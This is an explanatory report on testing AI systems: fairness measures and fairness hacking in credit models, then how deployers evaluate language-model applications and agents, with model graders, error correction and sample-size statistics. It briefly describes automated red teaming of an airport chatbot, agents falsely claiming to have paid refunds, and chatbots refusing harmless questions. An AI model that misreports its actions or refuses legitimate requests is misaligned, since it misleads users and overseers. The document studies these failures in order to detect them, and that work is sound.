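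The guide and the sample report also swap the definitions of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. They describe the false positive rate as the share of errors among actual positives, here the defaulters, when it should be the share among actual negatives, the good payers. A reader who applied the printed definition of the false positive rate to groups A and B would get 25% for both and find no gap.

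The sample report's figures have another problem, which a reader can find without access to the model. The annex lists gaps between the genders on eight rates, for each of the two classes (default and no default). Many of these rates are complements. If 25% of flags are wrong, 75% are right, so the gender gap must be the same for both. Wrongly predicting default is also the same error as failing to predict repayment. The 16 figures should therefore contain at most four different values, but the annex has eight. For one class, it gives a gap of 0.04 in the share of wrong predictions and 0.026 in the share of right ones. The figures may be placeholders for a mock model. In a real report, such a mismatch would justify asking for the underlying counts.

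### Fairness hacking

A company can look fair without being fair by choosing a favourable measure. Meding and Hagendorff call this fairness hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They distinguish between hacking through the choice of groups and hacking through the choice of measure.

A tester hacks the groups by keeping one measure and adding or dropping characteristics such as age or marital status. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random characteristics and a model with no built-in bias. Some characteristics still showed large gaps by chance, so anyone free to choose the characteristic could "find" discrimination or its absence.

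The usual protection is to demand stronger evidence when testing more characteristics, but a company could abuse that too, by adding a hundred irrelevant characteristics to make a gap statistically insignificant. Meding and Hagendorff also trained a model on a real American survey of medical spending to predict how much care people use, and compared groups on 134 characteristics. On one measure, the gap between racial groups was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) from 0.3 to 23.8. After the correction for 134 comparisons, the interval ran from a gap of 33.4 points in the same direction to 9.3 points in the other, so the gap was no longer statistically significant.

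A tester hacks the measure by keeping the groups fixed and reporting only the measures that look good. In the same survey data, four of 12 measures pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people. Two measures pointed to bias against widowed people and ten to bias against everyone else. Statistical corrections don't help here, because the measures can disagree even when every gap is real.

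These experiments show that fairness hacking is possible, but not that companies do it. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse Northpointe or ProPublica of it. A team could choose a flattering measure in good faith, especially with a decision tree to guide it, and an outsider who sees only the chosen measure can't tell whether it did.

They recommend that testers choose the groups and the measure in advance, justify the choice and report confidence intervals. In 2023 they knew of no standard fairness package that calculated these intervals by default. They are less sure that testers should report every measure, because contradictory results can confuse readers, although a full list can expose hidden moral assumptions.

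The sample report lists all its measures on page 67 of 71. But the toolkit lets users design their own reports, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* offers the chosen measures and the full list as separate report items, so a user can include the chosen measures without the full list.

A simpler safeguard would be to print the raw counts for each group. For group A these are 300 defaulters flagged, 100 good payers flagged, 100 defaulters cleared and 500 good payers cleared; for group B they are 150, 50, 50 and 750, in the same order. A reader can calculate every measure in the table above from these eight numbers, whichever one the company prefers, but could not tell from them which characteristics the company left out.

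### What reviews and interviews found

The World Privacy Forum's review reported that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic. According to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, the review closely examined 18 tools from countries including Singapore, and more than a third had "critical flaws". "Critical flaws" seems too strong, because the count includes tools that merely mention one of the measures. The finding dates from 2023, and publishers may have revised their tools since.

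Besides SHAP and a similar method called LIME, Kaye and Dixon examine the four-fifths rule. Under American hiring guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the credit example, the model approves 60% of group A and 80% of group B. Group A's rate is 75% of group B's, so it would fall below the 80% threshold.

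Even in American hiring, the rule is only a first check, because smaller differences can be discriminatory and larger ones can have a legitimate explanation. Kaye and Dixon object that programmers have built the 80% threshold into fairness software for other purposes and other countries, where it has no legal basis and users may not know its origin. The AI Verify sample report handles this better by listing the ratio as "disparate impact", with a note that values closer to 1 are better and no threshold at 80%.

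Many organisations never get as far as running a fairness test. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises earlier interview studies in which practitioners found fairness toolkits hard to learn and wanted teaching material built in. *Bita* (2025), which presents a chatbot that helps people test for fairness, attributes the limited use of existing tools partly to thin documentation and to software that no longer runs properly because programs it relies on have changed.

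Whether teams test for fairness depends on their priorities as well as on how usable the toolkit is. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), eight of 26 interviewees reported little or no evaluation of fairness, with no formal measures or only improvised checks. Sixteen described putting functional features ahead of fairness. A better toolkit would not change those priorities, but a request for results from a customer or regulator might.

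There is also little evidence that toolkits improve the systems people test with them. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper based on a workshop with researchers, companies and government, found little sign that organisations widely use the hundreds of tools in the OECD's catalogue. It also warns of "checkbox compliance", in which an organisation completes the exercise without changing anything, though a workshop can't measure how common that is.

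*Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compares how organisations have used tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore. Kaye concludes that publishers should assess their tools before release, but that some shortcomings may appear only in use. A careful reading of a sample report would catch others, such as an applicant's gender being given as 233,600.

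## Testing an application built on a language model

A credit model gives one of two answers, and the bank eventually learns which was right. A chatbot can word a correct or wrong answer in hundreds of ways, so a person or a program has to judge each answer. The deployer also has more to test, because the language model is only one part of the product.

### The application and the model inside it

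IMDA describes the parts that developers typically add to the model. An input filter screens what the user types. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, such as which topics to avoid. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the organisation's own documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

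The same weakness can look different in a model and in an application. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of invented facts. A general-purpose model might make up a historical event, while a shop's customer service chatbot might make up a refund policy. An AI agent might pay the wrong refund, or claim to have paid one when it hasn't. The model's vendor can't test for these mistakes because it has never seen the shop's refund policy.

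A high score for the model is weak evidence about the product. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a guide by practitioners at the consultancy Thoughtworks, point out that the top model on a coding leaderboard may repeatedly break a financial firm's formatting rules. They would use public benchmarks to choose a model, and tests on the deployer's own tasks to decide whether the product is ready. They also warn that parts which work separately can fail together. In an application that searches documents to answer questions, the search may find accurate passages and the model may write fluently, yet the answer may contain a claim that appears in none of the passages.

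A low score for the model can also mislead, because the application's filters may block the answers that lowered it. The Institute therefore recommends that testers use the application as users do, with its filters, tools and any memory of past conversations switched on. They should also disconnect the test version from live systems, so that testing a refund doesn't send money to a real customer.

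### Inputs, measure and grader

IMDA compares a test to an exam. The inputs are the question paper, which may come with an answer key. The measure is the marking scale, and the grader is the teacher.

Test inputs should resemble what users will send. To test an application that helps with medical paperwork, IMDA would use summaries like those clinicians write rather than multiple-choice questions about medicine. It also wants the inputs to vary and to include misspelt and badly worded requests.

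The same answers can get different scores depending on the measure. The AI Verify Foundation's report on the 2025 pilot warns about "faithfulness", a common score for how well a summary matches its source. Some tools count the statements that the source supports, and others count the statements that it doesn't contradict. Suppose a summary makes ten statements, of which the source supports seven, contradicts one and doesn't mention two. The first method gives a score of 70% and the second gives 90%, although the model may have invented the two unmentioned statements. Completeness scores can also mislead if they give every fact equal weight. A colonoscopy summary that includes nine of ten facts would score 90% even if the missing fact were the number of polyps.

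There are three main kinds of grader. Rules written in code are cheap and always grade the same answer the same way, but they miss correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Human experts can recognise such answers but can't read tens of thousands of responses. Where rules are too rigid and experts too slow, testers use a model grader, which is a language model that judges the answers.

### A run in Project Moonshot

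Project Moonshot, the Foundation's toolkit for these applications, packages all three parts. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* takes a user through a test for data disclosure:

1. The tester selects the application from a list of connections and enters its API key, a password that lets Moonshot send it messages.
2. The tester picks a "cookbook", which is Moonshot's name for a bundle of tests on one risk.
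3. This bundle needs a model grader, so the tester enters a second key for GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI.
4. The tester names the run, decides how many prompts to use and starts it.
5. Moonshot converts the final score into a grade from A to E. The tester can download a report, or a data file with every prompt, every answer and its evaluation.

In the guide's example the system gets an A. To interpret that grade, a reader needs to know what was in the bundle. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the contents, some of which appear here:

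| Test | Prompts | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 17,487 | Fixed answers |
| Facts about Singapore | 276 | Fixed answers |
| Violent crime, hate, self-harm and similar topics (AILuminate) | 100 per topic | Llama Guard 2, a model built to spot unsafe text |
| Financial, medical, legal and electoral advice (AILuminate) | 25 per field | Llama Guard 2 |
| Privacy (AILuminate) | 100 | GPT-4o |
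| Hidden or hostile instructions (CyberSecEval) | 251 | GPT-4o |
| Toxic language (Real Toxicity Prompts) | 198,884 | A toxicity classifier |

The data disclosure bundle contains only the 100 privacy prompts. They come from AILuminate, a public benchmark, so they can't include questions about a particular hospital's patients. A medical chatbot could therefore get an A and still show a psychiatrist's notes to a receptionist.

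Other tests in the list also measure something narrower than their names suggest. The medical advice test checks that an application doesn't give "unqualified" advice, meaning advice without a disclaimer, so a wrong dose followed by "please consult a doctor" could pass. The general knowledge test mostly measures the underlying language model. An airport chatbot would lose marks for properly declining to discuss American history.

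The tester's settings also affect the grade. IMDA notes that users can replace the grader or write their own criteria, for instance to count refusals instead of harmful answers. This helps engineers, but an outsider who sees only an A doesn't know how many prompts, which grader or which criteria produced it. The downloadable data file contains most of this information, so it is much better evidence than the grade. The Foundation presents the grade as useful mainly for comparing applications or versions, and tells users to judge for themselves what is acceptable.

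### Benchmarks, attacks, simulated users and real cases

Moonshot's bundles are benchmarks, and their main advantage is that anyone can repeat them with the same prompts. They suit dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as hate speech. In the pilot, the testing firm AIDX used them to check the general content safety of a health assistant built by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. Benchmarks work less well for long conversations, because each question depends on the previous answer.

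Red teaming adapts its attacks to the application's answers. When Prism Eval tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, its software sent an attack, had a model grader score the reply, rewrote the attack and tried again. The test covered six areas, including hate, illegal activities and misinformation. The results show what a determined person can make the chatbot do, but not how often travellers will see a bad answer, because the attacks are deliberately unlike ordinary questions and the success rate depends on how long the software keeps trying.

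Another firm, Guardrails AI, tested AskMax with simulated users. It defined a set of typical users with the airport's staff, then had a language model write large numbers of questions they might ask. This can uncover failures that an attacker wouldn't look for, such as a refusal to answer a harmless question. The airport counted these refusals, which would score well on a test of safety alone. GovTech Singapore's *Project Kaleidoscope* also generates test questions from invented users. Such users reflect the tester's idea of the public, though, and real travellers may be vaguer, angrier or in more of a hurry.

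Data from the use case itself, such as the past colonoscopy reports that Changi General Hospital had, comes closest to real work. But new applications have few past cases, and experts have to prepare the right answers. Verify AI tested a road safety chatbot with questions that a language model wrote from the document the chatbot uses. This method can produce plenty of questions, but they will tend to use the document's words and be answerable from it. A driver might describe a roundabout without knowing the word, or ask about something the document doesn't cover.

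To report how often its application goes wrong in normal use, a deployer needs real cases, or simulated ones that it has compared with real ones. A red team's failure rate can't support such a report, but a single successful attack refutes the claim that an attack is impossible.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The 2025 pilot provides the best public record of how organisations test such applications. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in February. They released the findings on 29 May, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The 17 deployers and 16 testing firms came from Singapore and eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, which ruled out prototypes. An outside firm had to run technical tests on the whole application.

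The deployers named the risks that mattered to them, and the testing firms then worked with them on how to test a selection. The outside firms brought skill and some independence, but the organisations being tested still decided what the testing was about. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how these organisations test, but not of how well their applications work.

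Fifteen of the 17 applications summarised text and 13 searched documents. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person involved before the output took effect. Inaccuracy was the most commonly tested risk, in 15 cases. Nine cases tested for breaches of regulations or internal rules, nine for unsafe content, five for damage to reputation and five for unfair bias. Only three tested security and three improper disclosure of data, perhaps because so many of the applications were internal. During the pilot, deployers did not test some of the risks they rated as high priority.

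Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Prism Eval and Verify AI, which generated theirs automatically, used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many of the tests took the deployer and tester 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The teams spent much of that time deciding what to test and how, which left little for running the tests. These hours are a modest commitment for a bank or an airport, so the time required is not by itself a good reason to skip testing entirely.

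The most common difficulty, in 13 cases, was finding or generating suitable test data. Slow or limited connections to the application caused problems in five cases, as did confidentiality, privacy and security rules. Four testers could not see enough of what happened inside the application, four struggled to get time with experts, and three got inconsistent results because the application answered the same question differently each time.

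Some figures in the June version of the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) disagree. According to the text, 14 cases used model graders, 13 used human reviewers and ten used fixed rules, but the accompanying table gives 13, 14 and nine. Someone may have swapped the first two figures, although that wouldn't explain the third. The summary also describes test data specific to the use case as the most common kind, but the chart shows nine such cases and ten with simulation. The Foundation had corrected a chart label from the May version, which called the bar for benchmarks "Classification or Recommendation", but it left the conflicting totals. It is still safe to say that 13 or 14 of the 17 cases used model graders and about as many used human reviewers. Readers can spot these inconsistencies only because the Foundation published the details along with the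 totals.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has run since 7 July 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation. In two of its cases, Knovel Engineering tested AI agents at the property company CDL, and Vulcan tested a public chatbot run by the supermarket group FairPrice.

### Checking the steps inside the hospital's summariser

Most of these tests covered only the application's output. IMDA calls this output testing and contrasts it with component testing, which checks the application's parts. A tester can run one part alone, or switch it off and see how the application's behaviour changes.

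When an application searches documents, it is useful to test the search separately from the model's answers. If a staff chatbot gives a wrong answer about parental leave, the search may have found an outdated policy, or the model may have misread the right one. A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked either, since the model may have guessed. QuantPi, which tested an investment research assistant in the pilot, therefore scored the search separately. One of its measures was mean reciprocal rank, which gives each search 1 point if the first relevant document is first in the results, 1/2 if it is second and 1/4 if it is fourth, then averages the points across searches. Three searches with those positions would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58.

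Changi General Hospital's summariser extracts the eight facts and then recommends a follow-up schedule. The hospital's original test scored the final summary as a whole. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) explains how the testing firm SoftServe tested the two steps separately. SoftServe compared each extracted fact with the experts' answer. It also wrote the American follow-up guidelines as rules in code, so that a program could work out which recommendation follows from a given set of facts.

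The combined results locate the fault:

| Extracted facts | Final recommendation | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model misapplied the guidelines |
| Wrong | Wrong, but follows from the wrong facts | The model misread the report |
| Wrong | Right | The model misread the report, and the error happened not to matter |

The last row describes the hidden errors that SoftServe found, which can arise because different facts may lead to the same recommendation. Suppose a guideline calls for an early follow-up examination if a patient has many polyps or one large polyp. If the model gets the size wrong for a patient with many polyps, the recommendation is still right. For a patient with one polyp, the same mistake could delay the next examination by years.

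SoftServe used rules written in code, rather than a model grader, to judge whether a recommendation was acceptable. But it found unusual cases that the code didn't cover. The answer key may also have had errors. SoftServe converted the experts' answers into a standard format, and according to the pilot's table, a language model extracted facts as part of the evaluation. SoftServe ran all but one of its five planned checks, omitting the check that the answer key was consistent with itself.

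The hospital also changed its prompt slightly for the test, so that the summariser would list the eight facts in a form a program could read. A small change like this can affect how a language model behaves, so an outsider would want to know whether the hospital then put the tested version into use or went back to the old one.

### When a language model grades the answers

A model grader receives the user's question, the application's answer and a set of criteria, and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. It returns a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". It was popular in the pilot because it can grade thousands of answers overnight.

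The score depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. "Does this summary give a polyp size that differs from the report?" has one answer, while "Is this summary accurate and helpful?" leaves the grader to decide how much each quality counts. Leigh Bates of PwC, in a guest article in the pilot report, writes that complex assessments need longer and more specific instructions, and that finding them takes trial and error. This is risky when a deployer grades its own application, because each new wording may change the score and the team may stop rewording once the score looks good. The team can avoid this by settling the wording on one set of answers and reporting the score on another.

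IMDA lists several known biases in model graders. They may score longer answers higher, and may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. They can also have the weakness they are supposed to detect, such as missing a veiled insult. A model trained for one kind of grading is more consistent, but may do badly at anything else.

The last problem is worse when the application and the grader share a model. If a language model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, an application built on it may repeat the error, and a grader built on it may mark that answer correct. Anyone who followed Moonshot's guide to test an application built on GPT-4o would be using GPT-4o to grade its own output. Bates acknowledges the risk but says that PwC has not observed it in its assessments so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because he gives no figures and PwC has built its testing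 tools around model graders. A deployer could check by having experts mark a sample of answers, then comparing how many of the answers they rejected a grader from the same model family passes with how many a grader from a different vendor passes.

Comparing the grader's judgements with those of experts is the main protection against all these biases. Shahul E.S. of Ragas, which makes evaluation software, advises teams to grade one to three qualities, to use pass or fail where the boundary is clear, and to have the experts write down their reasons. Teams can then use those reasons to improve the grader's instructions.

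The percentage of verdicts on which the grader and the experts agree is the usual summary of such a comparison, but it can be badly misleading. If 95% of an application's answers are good, a grader that passes every answer will agree with the experts 95% of the time while catching none of the bad ones. It is more informative to report separately the share of bad answers the grader catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags.

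### Correcting the score for the grader's mistakes

With those two figures, a tester can estimate the true failure rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Let b be the true share of bad answers, c the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The share that it reports as bad, r, consists of real catches and false alarms:

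r = c × b + f × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives:

b = (r − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a grader flags 60% of an application's bad answers and 1% of its good ones. If it flags 4% of all the answers, the true share of bad answers is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. If the application needs 95% good answers to pass, it appears to pass with 96% but actually fails with about 94.9%.

Of 10,000 answers, about 508 are bad and 9,492 are good. The grader flags 305 of the bad answers and 95 of the good ones, a total of 400, or 4%. The 95 false alarms only partly offset the 203 bad answers it misses.

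The grader's error can make an application look better or worse than it is. With this grader, the reported and true failure rates are equal when 2.4% of answers are bad. The grader overstates failure rates below that level and understates those above it, so true rates of 1% and 20% would be reported as 1.6% and 12.8%. An uncorrected grader therefore makes applications look more alike than they are, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose between them.

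The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of c and f, which come from a sample that experts have marked. If the 1% came from 100 good answers of which the grader flagged one, flagging one more would have made the corrected failure rate (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 3.4%, and the application would pass. It would also pass if f stayed at 1% but the grader caught 70% of bad answers rather than 60%, because the rate would then be 4.3%.

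Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a method for deciding which answers the experts should mark. When most answers are good, the grader's mistakes about good answers affect the estimate most. In this example, their formula gives the narrowest interval when the experts mark about four good answers for every bad one. A deployer might instead collect mainly failures, because they are more interesting to study.

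A weak grader can make the correction useless. If the grader flags bad answers hardly more often than good ones, c − f is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a small error in the estimates into a large one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and against reusing the same error rates for a different model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and treats the expert-marked sample as independent of the answers under test.

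Deployers may want to reuse the grader's measured error rates because experts are expensive. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad answers changes, provided the grader remains equally good at recognising good and bad ones. That condition may not hold after the vendor updates the application's model. If the new model makes subtler mistakes, the grader may catch 40% of them instead of 60%. If the grader then reported that 4% of answers were bad, the true share would be 7.7%, but a deployer using the old error rates would calculate 5.1%.

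*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, uses this correction. The researchers used an automated judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On a marked sample, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The sample had no pairs in which people had written both comments, so they call applying the rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". A deployer should be equally open in its report about where its error rates come from.

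The correction also doesn't identify which answers the grader missed. This matters for the hard gates described earlier, where a single failure is unacceptable. If an application gives one dangerous answer in a test, a grader with a 60% catch rate has a 40% chance of passing it, in which case the report will show zero failures. People need to read the answers in these categories themselves, or at least use a grader that catches nearly every failure and accept many false alarms.

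Automated red teaming can overstate how often an application fails. An attack program that keeps rewriting its prompts until the grader reports a failure will also find harmless answers that the grader wrongly marks as failures. With a 1% false alarm rate, about 100 of every 10,000 harmless replies would be counted as successful attacks. A person should confirm the successful attacks before anyone reports them.

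### How deployers test agents

Agents act in several steps, which gives a grader more to judge. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends measuring both the outcome and how the agent reached it. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, a tester can check that it used the right tools in the right order. That check would be unfair to an agent that is free to choose its own steps, so the tester should check the result instead, such as whether the right file has the right contents. The Institute also recommends comparing what the agent did with what it claims to have done. A grader that reads only the agent's final message would miss a false claim that a refund had been issued.

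Deployers often do much simpler testing in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, collecting data on 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human checking, 52% model graders and 42% fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share who used human checking at all, although the paper's summary describes them as depending "primarily" on human evaluation.

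Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected results). They relied on users' reactions, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. The other five built their own test sets. Every team that used a model to grade responses also used human reviewers. In two cases, the grader rated its confidence in each response, experts checked the low-confidence responses, and the team also sampled the high-confidence ones. That sample is essential because experts would otherwise never see the mistakes that the grader rated with high confidence.

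The sample over-represents the researchers' own contacts and teams whose agents had been deployed, so the figures are rough. They also date from 2025, when 68% of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Checking by hand gets harder as agents work longer on their own.

The interviews suggest that many teams go without benchmarks because good ones are hard to build. In regulated fields, some teams spent months collecting cases and having experts label them. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals for medical care, finds out about some of the agent's mistakes only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late.

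## How much a number of tests can show

A team that builds its own test set has to decide how many cases to include. An application that passes 50 tests without a bad answer may be excellent, but it may also get one answer in 30 wrong, because an application with that error rate would still pass all 50 tests nearly one time in five.

### Fifty tests and no failures

Suppose an application fails each test with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

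1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

| Number of tests | Upper limit on the failure rate if none fail (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1% |
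|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | over 99.99% |

IMDA's Starter Kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It calls this good practice, says there is no "magic number" and advises using more edge cases where the risk is higher. Sets of this size are good for finding common faults. If an application gets one answer in ten wrong, 30 tests will produce at least one wrong answer 96% of the time.

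Sets of 50 tests are much too small to show that errors are rare. After 50 correct answers about drug allergies, a hospital still can't rule out that its chatbot gets one in 20 wrong. The hard gates described earlier, which require zero failures, have the same weakness. Zero failures on 50 prompts about self-harm is compatible with a failure rate 30 times higher than zero failures on 1,600 would allow.

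### The 10,000-prompt figure

In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, Guardrails AI co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin writes that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit, but the correct number is about nine times as large.

A failure rate of 0.01% means p = 0.0001. For 99.99% confidence of seeing a failure, the chance of a clean run must be no more than 0.0001:

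0.9999ⁿ = 0.0001

n = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) = (−9.2103) / (−0.000100005) ≈ 92,100

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 63%

The mistake may come from knowing that a failure with a rate of 0.01% happens on average once in 10,000 prompts. There is still a 37% chance that it won't happen at all in that many prompts. With 10,000 prompts, testers can detect a failure with 99.99% confidence only if its rate is at least about 0.09%.

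Mohiuddin uses the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens his argument. The error matters more in official guidance, because a company that ran 10,000 prompts could cite the Starter Kit and claim 99.99% confidence when it should claim 63%. If none of the 10,000 failed, the company could still say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 0.03%.

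Mohiuddin's alternative is to simulate thousands of varied situations and report how often failures occur, for example one critical failure in 5,000 runs. That result is also less precise than it looks, because it is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900.

### Intervals around a score

Most tests produce some failures, and then a tester can calculate a confidence interval for the true rate. Consider again the hypothetical hospital whose summariser got 188 of 200 reports right against a pass mark of 97%. The textbook formula is:

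score ± 1.96 × √[score × (1 − score) / n]

This gives 94% plus or minus 3.3 points, or 90.7% to 97.3%. The hospital's 97% mark is inside that range, but the formula is an approximation that works poorly for small tests and for scores near 100%. The Wilson score interval instead includes every true accuracy for which a score of 94% would not be surprising. It runs from 89.8% to 96.5%, which excludes the 97% mark.

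*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested the textbook method for calculating confidence intervals on simulated data. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average across true accuracies from 0 to 100%, and the intervals are less reliable near the top of the range, which deployers mostly care about. For example, an application that is right 98% of the time gets a perfect score on 50 questions in 36% of attempts. The textbook interval then runs from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the application never fails. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

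A pass mark is also a much weaker standard than it seems if the deployer compares it only with the score. A summariser that scores exactly 97% on 200 reports meets a 97% pass mark, although its Wilson interval extends down to 93.6%. To be 95% confident that the true error rate was no higher than 3%, the hospital could allow only one error in the 200 reports. A deployer that sets a pass mark should therefore say whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to reach it.

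### Three assumptions behind the arithmetic

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble a random draw from real use. Suppose 5% of the questions sent to a medical chatbot are about children and the test set has none. The chatbot could get every question about children wrong and pass 200 tests without an error. The table would give an upper limit of 1.5%, even though the true failure rate would be at least 5%.

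Adding edge cases, as IMDA advises, makes a test better at finding faults, but, as with red teaming, the failure rate then no longer measures how often ordinary users get bad answers. A deployer can avoid this problem by using a random sample of real inputs to estimate the rate and a separate set of difficult cases to find faults. It should not combine the two results into one percentage.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. Test data are scarce, so IMDA suggests generating more from a small set of examples. If a tester takes 40 real questions and has a language model write four new versions of each, the result is 200 prompts but much less than 200 prompts' worth of evidence. An application that understands the original will probably understand the rewordings. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as:

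N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here N is the number of prompts, m is the number of versions of each question, and ρ measures how closely the results for different versions agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.5, the 200 prompts give about as much information as 67 independent ones. A run with no failures would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 4.4% instead of 1.5%. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts call for the same caution because they came from only 1,600 basic ones.

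Finally, the grader has to be accurate. If it catches only 60% of bad answers and flags none in 200 tests, the upper limit on the rate of bad answers rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

### Right once or right every time

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run may miss a failure. *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Google released in November 2026, measures how much this matters (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

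The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also counted a family of four versions of a question as solved only if the model got all four right in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By that standard, the five models averaged 86%. They scored 100% when one success among repeated attempts was enough.

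A deployer could truthfully describe the same model as 100%, 97% or 86% reliable. Readers therefore need to know how many times the tester asked each question, and whether one right answer was enough to pass or every answer had to be right.

The results also show that failures are far from independent. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time regardless of the question, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure was 86%, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of families. Engineers can find these persistent faults more easily than random ones, but a user whose question belongs to one of those families is unlikely to get a correct answer by asking again.

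These percentages don't transfer directly to a hospital or an airport. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the exam over-represents questions that models get wrong. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. An application that only reads text may therefore be more consistent.

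IMDA recommends repeating tests and looking at the average, lowest and highest scores. A deployer that can't afford to repeat everything may run the full set once and repeat a smaller part, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. This is a sensible way to save money, but it will miss some unstable answers. A prompt that fails half the time has an even chance of passing the first run, and if that answer looks clearly good, the deployer won't repeat the prompt. Also repeating a random sample of the prompts that passed would catch some of these.

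Repeated runs can't replace new prompts. If a tester runs 50 prompts ten times each and sees no failures, treating these as 500 independent tests would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. But if the application answers each prompt the same way every time, the nine repeats add no information and the limit is still 5.8%. IMDA discusses confidence intervals as a way to analyse results across runs. An interval calculated only from the differences between runs shows how consistent the application is on those prompts, but doesn't account for the chance involved in choosing them.

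If the results vary a lot, IMDA suggests lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. This makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. An application that used to get a question wrong three times in ten may now get it right every time, or wrong every time.

### Small groups inside a large test

An application can score well overall and still work badly for one group of users. IMDA therefore wants testers to break results down, for example by medical field, by age and race, or by type of attack. Each group then has fewer cases. If 20 of the hospital's 200 reports came from patients with a rare bowel disease and the summariser got all 20 right, the upper limit on its error rate for those patients would be 13.9%.

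Small groups can also produce false alarms. Suppose a summariser is wrong 5% of the time for everyone, and a tester divides 200 reports into ten groups of 20. There is a 54% chance that at least one group will have three or more errors, an apparent error rate of 15% or higher.

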